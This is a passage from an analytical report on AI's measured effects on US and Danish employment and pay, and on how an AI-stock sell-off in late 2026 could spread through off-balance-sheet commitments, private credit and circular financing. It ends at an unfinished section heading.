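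The figures for office work are mixed. Professional and business services, which include law firms, consultancies and many other employers of office staff, have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. The information sector, which includes software publishers and the media, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October 2026. Employment in insurance has fallen for 13 months in a row, according to Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor. Still, unemployment in October was lower among Americans with a university degree, at 2.6 percent, than among those who had only finished high school, at 3.8 percent.

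Pay is a bigger concern. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent in the year to November, which Zhao notes was the slowest growth since May 2021. Prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour of work bought about 0.7 percent less than a year earlier.

The combination of low unemployment, falling real pay and heavy investment looks rather like the boom that Fornaro and Wolf modelled, in which inflation lowers real wages enough to keep people employed despite automation. This doesn't show that automation is responsible, because tariffs and energy costs can also raise prices. A shortage of workers would normally push pay up.

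### Output, the labour share and household spending

Citrini's "Ghost GDP" predicts that output will rise while household spending shrinks. The American economy did grow, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate. But the government raised its estimate partly because of consumer spending, according to Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The other reason was business investment, which AI data centre construction is driving.

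Workers' share of US income is falling, as the scenario requires. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (the total income earned in producing the country's output) in the third quarter. The International Business Times reports in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half. However, the share had been falling slowly for decades before ChatGPT, and many economists blame globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies.

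The effect on demand depends on how much more of each extra dollar workers spend than owners do. In the earlier example, the clerk spends 80 cents and the shareholder 30. At those rates, moving one percentage point of national income from workers to owners reduces spending by half a percent of national income. An economy growing at 4 percent can absorb that for a year or two, but it would struggle with a collapse in labour's share of income like the one in Imas's example.

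Productivity figures don't suggest that machines are suddenly doing the work of millions of people either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the past year, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. If machines were replacing that much human work, productivity should be rising sharply, because companies would produce as much with far fewer hours of labor.

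For now, the national accounts contradict the strong version of Ghost GDP. But if real hourly pay is falling while consumption grows, households may be relying on rising share prices to fund their spending, which would make a stock market crash more damaging.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

To look for AI's effects, researchers usually rank occupations by exposure, a measure of how much of a job's work AI could do or assist with. A highly exposed job will not necessarily disappear. Bookkeeping is highly exposed and roofing is not, so if AI is destroying jobs, employment should grow more slowly in bookkeeping than in roofing.

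Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, make this comparison with records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by exposure and look at each age group separately.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

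Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Fewer young workers left or lost exposed jobs than in 2022, but employers hired fewer replacements.

The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use it. The AI company Anthropic publishes figures on the tasks people bring to its Claude models, and separates automation, where the user hands over the task, from collaborative use, where the user works with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations where automation was common. Growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation above average on that measure. Collaborative use is not linked to lower employment, and among workers over 40 it is linked to slightly higher employment.

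Their proposed explanation is that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, such as programming rules or accounting standards. New graduates mostly have that kind of knowledge. Older colleagues also know things that are harder for AI to learn, such as which client will complain and which part of the software tends to break.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers halves, from 18 percentage points to 9. In an alternative sample of firms, it falls from 19 points to 6, a gap that could be due to chance. It's hard to know whether the adjusted or unadjusted estimates are better. If something unrelated to AI hurt graduate jobs in general, the adjusted ones are. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education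 removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, where it may have been zero. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly for education, health care and public administration. A real problem in white-collar industries is therefore quite likely, but the national figure is probably well below 19 percent.

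Another problem is that a fixed set of firms leaves out new ones. If a programmer joins a new start-up instead of an established bank, the data reflect the job the bank didn't fill but not the one the start-up did. In summarising their results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledge that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

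Even if AI caused the entire gap, the number of missing jobs would be small. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly tracker that uses similar ADP data. About 57 percent of workers that age were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, which is roughly 4 percent of workers of all ages. A 21-point gap among them comes to slightly less than 1 percent of total employment over three and a half years, or about a quarter of a percent a year. In the earlier example of slow displacement, AI displaced four times as many people, and few outside the affected trades noticed.

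Young workers also don't fit the Citrini scenario well, because the damage in it comes from experienced professionals who stop spending and struggle with their mortgages. A 23-year-old who can't find a programming job may suffer for years, but usually has no large salary to lose.

### Checks in public surveys

Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the number of young workers in highly exposed jobs with the number in other jobs, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. It finds a relative shortfall of roughly 12 to 13 percent, but the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, and much of the gap comes from faster growth elsewhere.

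Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same survey to check whether the class of 2026 had unusual trouble finding work. They compared recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who hadn't been to college, and found no spike. A broader unemployment rate, which includes people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, was nearly two percentage points higher but hadn't risen significantly either.

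This is compatible with the payroll findings, because the two studies measure different things. If a graduate who hoped to write software takes a job in a hospital's admissions office instead, the ADP data show one fewer programmer than they otherwise would, but the unemployment rate does not rise. Small surveys can also miss modest changes in a group as narrow as recent graduates.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* is more sceptical that AI is causing young people's difficulties. Unemployment has risen over the past three years for both young graduates and young workers without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. If AI were the main cause, graduates should have suffered more. This argument is fairly strong for young people's unemployment as a whole, but weaker at ruling out an effect specifically on programmers or customer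 service staff, since 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly.

### Denmark's linked records

Exposure measures indicate which workers AI might affect, but not which employers have adopted it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) observed adoption directly through a survey they ran with Denmark's statistics office in late 2024. It covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations including accountants, journalists, software developers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations.

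One study compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. It found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also hired and fired at the same rate as those that didn't.

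Chatbots did change the work itself. Where employers encouraged their use, provided company versions and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used them and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 85 percent said they spent the saved time on other tasks. About 17 percent of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. This is early reinstatement, although new tasks within an existing job are not the same as new jobs.

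In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard find the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in the American data, but it is no steeper at workplaces that adopted chatbots than at those that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff, adopters should have cut back more. But Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find slower junior hiring at American companies that adopted AI. They identify adopters partly from job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well these capture the use of ordinary chatbots.

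Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can miss job losses at the non-adopters. If an accounting firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, the rival may be the one that stops hiring, and the comparison might even make AI look good for employment. It would also miss some of the demand externality, which falls partly on firms that have automated nothing.

The more serious weakness of the Danish records is that they end in December 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents that complete long tasks with little supervision. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with the broadest set of controls the American decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the earlier declines probably had other causes. The Danish records may therefore end soon after the effect began.

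Denmark is a useful test for other rich countries because its employers can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones, so strict employment law alone doesn't explain the lack of job losses there. In countries where dismissal is expensive, such as France or Japan, employers would be even more likely to respond to AI by not hiring. Early damage there would fall mainly on young people and temporary staff, and unemployment figures could change little for some time. But the American and Danish studies can't establish how much AI has affected jobs in Britain, the euro area, Japan or Korea, which differ in their industries, how fast their populations are ageing and how quickly their companies adopt AI.

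### The mix of occupations and the level of pay

The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) tracks the occupational mix, the share of American workers in each occupation. If two in every hundred workers moved from clerical jobs to nursing, the mix would change by two percentage points. The study compares how far the mix shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with the shifts during earlier periods of technological change.

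The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the acceleration had begun before AI was common at work. Occupations more exposed to AI showed no unusual change in employment or unemployment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains that large-scale automation should have reduced the share of workers in the occupations most at risk.

This method would detect a collapse in clerical work, but it isn't sensitive enough to detect a hiring freeze for people under 26. It also misses changes within an occupation, since an accountant who now spends half the day checking AI output is still counted as an accountant. The results date from October 2025, more than a year before the latest job figures.

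AI could also lower workers' pay while they keep their jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026) compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They estimate that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that use AI most, and find no effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

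Brynjolfsson and colleagues find nearly the reverse, a gap in employment with little difference in pay. The findings may conflict partly because the teams measure different things. The ADP figures cover only base salary, not bonuses, overtime or shares, so they could miss pay cuts in some of the most exposed jobs. Average pay in an occupation, on the other hand, can fall because better-paid people leave.

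Oddly, the losses in the Apollo results are largest among service workers and people in the bottom quarter of the pay scale, while top earners show no significant effect. That pattern is very different from a crisis among well-paid professionals. Even taken at face value, $28 billion is only about 0.2 percent of what American workers earn in a year, too little to cause a slump in consumer spending.

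### Layoffs that employers and workers attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*, which summarises the figures for January to September 2025, lists 17,375 cuts that employers attributed to AI, 208,227 to economic conditions and 293,753 to the federal government's cost-cutting programme. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts attributed to AI over those nine months equal about 1 percent of one month's total.

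These counts are a weak measure of AI's effect and could overstate or understate it. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff and customers. A company may also cut jobs to pay for data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs but doesn't do the work of the people who lost their jobs. The counts also leave out jobs that companies never advertise, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find most of the change in hiring.

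Workers' own accounts give a much larger number. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a July and August 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had got a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent believed AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement.

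If the 3 percent figure holds for the whole workforce, about 5 million Americans have lost a job to AI since 2023. But 3 percent of this sample is fewer than 40 people, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 percent. Workers also often don't know why their employer let them go. The survey was of workers, so most of those who answered yes seem to have found other work, and people who lost a job and gave up looking may not have been asked.

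The gap between 17,375 announced cuts and 5 million reported losses is far too large for the different dates to explain. Neither number is a good estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed.

### Other causes of the same figures

Several other changes in the job market happened as AI spread. Some look like damage from AI, and others could hide it.

| Other cause | Its effect on the figures | Likely error about AI |
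|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, which rose from March 2022 | Companies borrow less and hire fewer people | AI looks worse |
| Over-hiring in the pandemic | Exposed occupations shrink back to normal | AI looks worse |
| Remote work | Employers avoid juniors who need supervision | AI looks worse |
| Lower immigration | Fewer people look for work, so unemployment falls | AI looks milder |
| Ageing | Retirements open up jobs and shrink the labour force | AI looks milder |

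Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations. When they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points. The sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt office work. The gap also remains when they exclude technology companies, where over-hiring was most notorious.

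The pandemic explains part of the decline in exposed occupations. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after late 2022, when relative employment was already back to its earlier level, so over-hiring is a poor explanation for them.

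Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method as closely as they could to the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work. The effects of remote work and AI may be linked, because organising work so that people can do it from home also makes it easier to hand to software.

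Some of the recent weakness in employment has little to do with AI. The Stanford tracker shows that employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.6 percent over the past year even in the occupations least exposed to AI, such as home health care and cleaning.

### How large an effect could be hidden

The unemployment rate limits how many people AI can have put out of work. If AI accounted for more than one percentage point of the 4.0 percent, unemployment from every other cause would be below 3 percent, a level the United States last had in 1953. Even if AI had caused the entire 1 million decline in the labour force, which is implausible, counting those people as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent. The fast displacement in the earlier example, which added 6 percentage points to unemployment, has clearly not happened.

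A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Losses of 100,000 jobs a month would not be statistically significant in any one month, but they would add up to 1.2 million over a year. If the labour force were also shrinking, the unemployment rate might not rise much. Payroll records also leave out freelance translators, illustrators and programmers, whose clients can replace them without laying anyone off.

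The payroll data in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August paper end in June 2026, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated its monthly tracker on 21 October. Companies can take months to reorganise around a new AI system, so most of the effects of the models released in the second half of 2026 are probably still to come.

All of this evidence also comes from years without a recession. Gopinath argued that profitable firms put off automation layoffs until a downturn. If so, low layoffs in a growing economy are weak evidence of how many jobs employers think they could do without.

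## What financial records show about an AI market crash

Those employment figures show no recession, but a crash in AI-related shares could cause one. American share prices peaked on 6 October 2026, and by 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen by more than a tenth. By early December the damage was still mostly limited to technology companies and their shareholders. But central banks had found trillions of dollars of commitments that AI companies do not record as debt, and these could spread losses from shareholders to lenders.

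### Three routes from share prices to households

The simplest way a market crash can spread to the wider economy is through the wealth effect. A couple whose retirement account drops from $500,000 to $400,000 may put off buying a car, and a dealer who loses enough of these sales eventually cuts hours or staff.

Cancelled investment affects the economy more slowly. A company whose shares have fallen raises less money from any new shares it sells, and its shareholders start asking what its data centres will earn. If it postpones building the next one, some of its suppliers' employees lose their jobs.

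The credit route begins when somebody cannot pay. Suppose that an AI start-up has rented a data centre and its revenue falls short:

1. The start-up stops paying rent.
2. The developer that built the data centre can't repay its loans.
3. The investment funds and insurers that made the loans lose money, and the funds' own investors ask for their cash back.
4. The funds sell other loans and bonds to pay them, which pushes down the prices of assets that have nothing to do with AI.
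5. Banks that lent to the funds, or that own the same assets, lose money as well. If the losses are large enough, banks stop lending to ordinary businesses and home buyers, or depositors rush to withdraw their money.

This is how an equity crash becomes a systemic banking crisis. Forced sales by investors who bought shares with borrowed money can also start the process at step 4. Hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since the data began in 2013, according to the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, as summarised in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) for the Chinese financial news service Yicai.

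The sequence can stop at any step. A richer company may have promised to cover the start-up's rent, or the fund may have the right to limit withdrawals. Banks may also have enough capital to absorb the loss and keep lending.

### The effect of a $10 trillion loss

Economists have measured the first route fairly well. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compares American counties whose residents own many shares with counties whose residents own few. When share prices rise nationally, the first group gains more wealth, and businesses that depend on local customers, such as restaurants, hire more people there. From this difference, the paper estimates that people spend about 3.2 cents more per year for each extra dollar of stock wealth.

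A range of 2 to 4 cents allows for some error in that estimate. If American households lost $10 trillion, they would cut their annual spending by $200 billion to $400 billion, or between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. That would noticeably slow an economy growing at 4 percent, and could stop growth in one growing at 1 percent.

The calculation leaves out some things that would make the slump worse, such as waiters and car dealers spending less after they lose their jobs. It also leaves out some that would make it milder, such as the share of the lost spending that would have gone on imports and the interest rate cuts the central bank might make.

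Losses could also be larger than $10 trillion. In an essay for The Economist in October 2025, Gopinath calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion and cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year on consumption, so the cut would be roughly $735 billion, or 3.7 cents for each dollar lost. Her estimate therefore depends on both a bigger crash and a wealth effect near the top of the range. She also calculated that investors outside the United States, such as European pension funds, would lose more than $15 trillion.

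Most Americans would lose little of this money themselves. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts show that the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, while the poorer half own about 1 percent. But people who own no shares may still lose their jobs, as a waiter might if the restaurant's regular customers stop coming.

### What the boom adds to the economy

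The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, even though the construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Most of the money is spent on imports, which add to other countries' output. Furman puts the total gain at about 0.6 percent when he includes the rise in share prices that accompanied the construction.

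Losing all of that would hurt, but it would amount to less than two months' growth at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. The damage would be greater if share prices fell below their level before the boom, or if investment collapsed later, once the boom had become a bigger part of the economy. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", so the United States can't yet count on them to make up for the lost investment.

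Part of the damage from cancelled data centres would fall on the countries that make the equipment, because so much of it is imported. Taiwan and South Korea sell many of the chips and have much smaller economies than the United States, so a drop in orders that barely affects American GDP could be a serious shock to them.

### Who has lent the money

AI companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but they now borrow heavily. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, summarises the Federal Reserve's findings. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31 percent of the year's new investment-grade debt (debt with a high credit rating) outside the financial sector, up from less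 than 6 percent in 2023.

Private credit is harder to track, because funds negotiate the loans directly and publish little about them. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) estimated in *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin, that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies. They also found that these borrowers paid about the same interest rates as other companies. That is odd if AI is an unusually uncertain business with unusually large potential rewards, as share prices imply. Lenders do not share in those rewards, so they should charge more interest to make up for the uncertainty.

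The riskier slices of data-centre debt belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to medium-sized firms) and other private lenders. Lichtenberg also reports that, according to the Fed, the largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds, utilities and the companies that developers set up to own individual projects.

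Banks rarely lose everything they have lent. If they lost 20 percent of this $1 trillion, a very high loss rate for a group of borrowers that includes Microsoft and electricity companies, the loss would be $200 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks suffered hypothetical losses of about $550 billion and still had more capital than the required minimum. This comparison somewhat understates the risk, because in a real recession the AI losses would come on top of losses on mortgages, credit cards and office loans.

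### Promises that do not count as debt

In stability reviews published in mid-November, the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) each tried to add up AI companies' off-balance-sheet commitments, which are amounts the companies have promised to pay but do not record as debt. A typical example is a signed lease on a building still under construction.

The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had more than $3 trillion in obligations that they do not record as debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects the debt they do record to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, an analysis by six ECB staff published in the same review as Puga (2026), included Anthropic as well and found more than $4 trillion in unrecorded obligations as of the second quarter of 2026. The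 ECB and the Fed used different methods, so the extra trillion cannot be attributed to Anthropic alone.

The Fed adds up payments due over decades without discounting later ones to present value, and it warns against comparing the total directly with debt. *How to Read an AI Headline*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), recalculated the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

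| Type of promise | Total | Largest single company |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Most of the total is therefore rent and orders for things the companies expect to use. Some of it may have little to do with AI, since Alphabet's contracts include energy and content. Guarantees, which require a company to pay if someone else fails to, make up only about 4 percent. In August, though, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio, which would raise the share to about 7 percent.

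Many of the rent and order commitments would still bind companies in a crash because they are "take-or-pay" contracts, which require the buyer to pay whether or not it wants the goods. Developers and suppliers have borrowed against these contracts, so a company that tried to get out of them would pass its problem on to its suppliers' lenders.

### How Meta's Hyperion deal works

The debt for Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is not on Meta's balance sheet. It legally belongs to a joint venture that Meta set up with funds managed by Blue Owl. The joint venture owns the campus and sold bonds to pay for it. The funds own 80 percent of the joint venture, and Meta owns 20 percent.

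Investors bought those bonds because Meta agreed to rent the whole campus, and the rent repays the bonds. Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease only when it can start using the property. So during construction, Meta reports no liability for the rent it has promised to pay.

When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said the first term of the lease was only four years, with an option to extend. A short lease also keeps the recorded liability small once the campus opens. But the short lease worried the bondholders, who could be left with an empty data centre in rural Louisiana and two decades of debt. Meta therefore gave them a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, it pays the difference, up to a limit that Cape Fear Advisors put at about $28 billion. Meta records nothing for this promise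 either, because it considers the payment improbable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guaranteed value is $20 billion and that Meta leaves when the campus would sell for only $8 billion. Meta then owes $12 billion that it had never reported among its debts. The bondholders are repaid, and Meta's shareholders take the loss.

Arrangements like this hide risk, but they also move it to a company that can bear it. Meta's business brings in more than $100 billion of cash a year. The Fed similarly says the biggest technology firms may absorb losses that would otherwise fall on weaker companies and their lenders. A guarantee is worth much less if it comes from a start-up, or if several come due in the same year that advertising revenue falls.

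Bond investors treated the deal as somewhat risky. The Hyperion bonds were rated A+ and paid 6.58 percent, more than two percentage points above American government bonds at the time.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier helps fund its own customers. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $8 billion of sales, although no outside customer has yet paid either company. The AI company can point to a large investor and a growing supply of computing power, so other investors value it more highly, which also raises the value of the chipmaker's stake.

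Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computers that use Nvidia's chips. Alphabet and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. According to ECB analysis reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the two companies record part of the increase as income when Anthropic's valuation rises. The Fed says chip designers may also guarantee the resale value of chips that customers have used as security for loans.

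This kind of financing is not fraudulent in itself. Carmakers often lend to car buyers, and this works if the buyers have wages. Circular financing works for AI if businesses and consumers eventually pay enough for AI services to cover the cost of the chips. But investors can no longer treat sales figures as independent evidence of whether they will. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wrote in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes the underlying demand "hard to gauge".

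It also means losses would come at the same time. If the AI company in the example failed, the chipmaker would lose a customer and the value of its investment, and it might also have to pay out on a guarantee. An analyst who counted only the lost sales would badly underestimate the damage.

### How closely this resembles 2008

The ECB's staff see several parallels between AI financing and the years before the 2008 crisis. Besides hidden debts and circular revenue, they point to credit ratings that bond investors seem to doubt, since large technology companies' borrowing costs have risen relative to those of other companies. They also point to loans that outlast the equipment they finance. An AI chip may be out of date in five years, when the borrower still has many payments left. As before 2008, much of the borrowing is building up outside the banks.

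Lichtenberg compares Hyperion with the investment vehicles that Citigroup kept off its books before 2008. In December 2007 the bank took $49 billion of the vehicles' assets back onto its balance sheet to prevent a forced sale. If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the debts to appear on technology companies' balance sheets more gradually.

Long-term bonds make a sudden run on AI financing less likely than the run on bank funding in 2008. Citigroup's vehicles had bought long-term assets with short-term loans, which lenders could refuse to renew within weeks. The owner of a twenty-year data-centre bond can sell it at a loss but can't demand early repayment. AI financing does have similar weak points, such as private credit funds whose investors can ask for their money back every few months.

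The same reviews are quite reassuring about banks. Vujčić writes that a fall in AI-related assets would not directly hit euro area banks hard, but it could hit funds and insurers with close links to them. He describes the banks as profitable, with plenty of capital and cash, and credits the reforms after the 2008 crisis. In the United States, according to 樊, the Fed found bank capital near its historical high and much less danger of deposit runs than in 2022. Household debt was below its historical median as a share of GDP, which supports Krugman's view that American households do not owe enough for AI losses to set off a debt crisis, though more people than usual had fallen behind on their car loans.

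In May 2026, the ECB also simulated a severe shock to global private credit markets. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that direct losses at euro area financial institutions were "limited". Insurers and pension funds lost more when the shock spread to shares, high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies. Their losses are less dangerous than losses at banks because people can't rush to withdraw their money from a pension fund, but they eventually lead to higher premiums or lower pensions.

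A simulation includes only the connections its designers know about. According to Lichtenberg, Barr makes this point about AI financing generally, warning that investors sell more in a panic when they can't tell who holds the risk. Central banks know less about private credit than about any other part of the system, so the judgement "limited" is less reliable there than it would be for mortgages.

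Other people in finance have become more worried about AI. The Fed asked 23 banks, funds and advisers in September and October which risks mattered most, and 87 percent, or about 20 of them, named AI, up from 50 percent in the spring. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks among their concerns, along with complicated financing and the possibility that weak AI earnings could drag down the whole market, so they were not all predicting a crash.

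### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Share prices began to fall before either central bank had published its warning. On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 5.5 percent, and AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes the day as a wipeout for companies tied to data centres. The fall left the index about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

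The wider market had a worse day on 20 November. The S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent and had its worst week in more than 18 months, and the Nasdaq lost all its gains for the year (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*). The S&P 500 had not had a correction, which is a fall of more than 10 percent from a peak, since March 2025.

Prices recovered somewhat and then fell again on 4 December, when the Nasdaq lost another 2.4 percent. OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20 percent below its target for the quarter. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 8 percent after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. Oracle's shares dropped to their lowest price in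 more than three years. OpenAI's sales matter to Oracle's shareholders because Oracle signed a contract in 2025 to supply OpenAI with computing power, which the Wall Street Journal valued at $300 billion.

These events look like the disappointment trigger. Investors were selling because a leading AI company's revenue had been flat for two months, not because AI had replaced too many workers. Two months of flat revenue is weak evidence about a technology's future, though. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) describes an ECB warning about another possible disappointment, competition from cheaper AI models. Cheaper models would hurt OpenAI's shareholders but help most companies that use AI.

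Rising interest rates probably explain some of the fall as well. A profit of $100 that a company will earn in ten years is worth about $68 today if safe investments pay 4 percent, but only $61 if they pay 5 percent. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by nearly one percentage point during 2026. AI companies expect to make most of their money far in the future, so higher rates reduce their share prices more than a supermarket's. But rates can't explain the fall on 4 December, because yields went down that day.

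### What had spread by early December

Little of the damage had reached the rest of the economy. On 4 December, technology shares in the S&P 500 fell by more than 3.8 percent, while health care and most other shares held up better. Consumer sentiment was improving, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The S&P 500, at 7,297, was still about 7 percent higher than at the end of 2025. A household that had held its shares all year was poorer than in October but still richer than in January, and may have seen no reason to cut its spending.

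Employment was weak, but the sell-off is an unlikely cause. The November figures cover the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, before the biggest fall in the S&P 500. If companies had been cancelling data centres, construction should also have weakened early. But James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, told Xinhua that construction and manufacturing were the only encouraging parts of the jobs report.

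The evidence on credit is older, because the Fed's review uses data only up to 28 October. Companies were still borrowing cheaply then. They paid more interest than the government, but the gap was below its long-term median, although it had risen slightly for the riskiest borrowers. Private credit already showed signs of strain. Shares in business development companies had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. This is step 3 in the earlier sequence, but the limits are meant to prevent step 4.

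The best sign that investors did not think banks were in danger in the weeks after October is that, on 4 December, they saw a 95 percent chance that the Fed would raise interest rates the following week. If they had believed banks were in danger, they would have expected the opposite.

Two months is also too short for a proper test. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues measured the effect of share prices on employment over two years, and companies rarely abandon a half-finished building. The autumn figures rule out an immediate collapse of credit or employment, but spending could still fall slowly during 2027.

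The real market peaked in the same month as the one in Citrini's scenario, probably by coincidence. Citrini's imagined fall of 38 percent is nearly four times the real fall by 20 November. In the scenario, layoffs and loan defaults come before the crash, which happens a year after the market's peak, whereas real share prices fell while unemployment was going down. Doubts about AI companies' revenue, which are almost absent from Citrini's scenario, caused much of the real fall. The sell-off is therefore poor evidence for Citrini's account of AI, even if share prices eventually fall as far as it imagined.

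### How much governments could do

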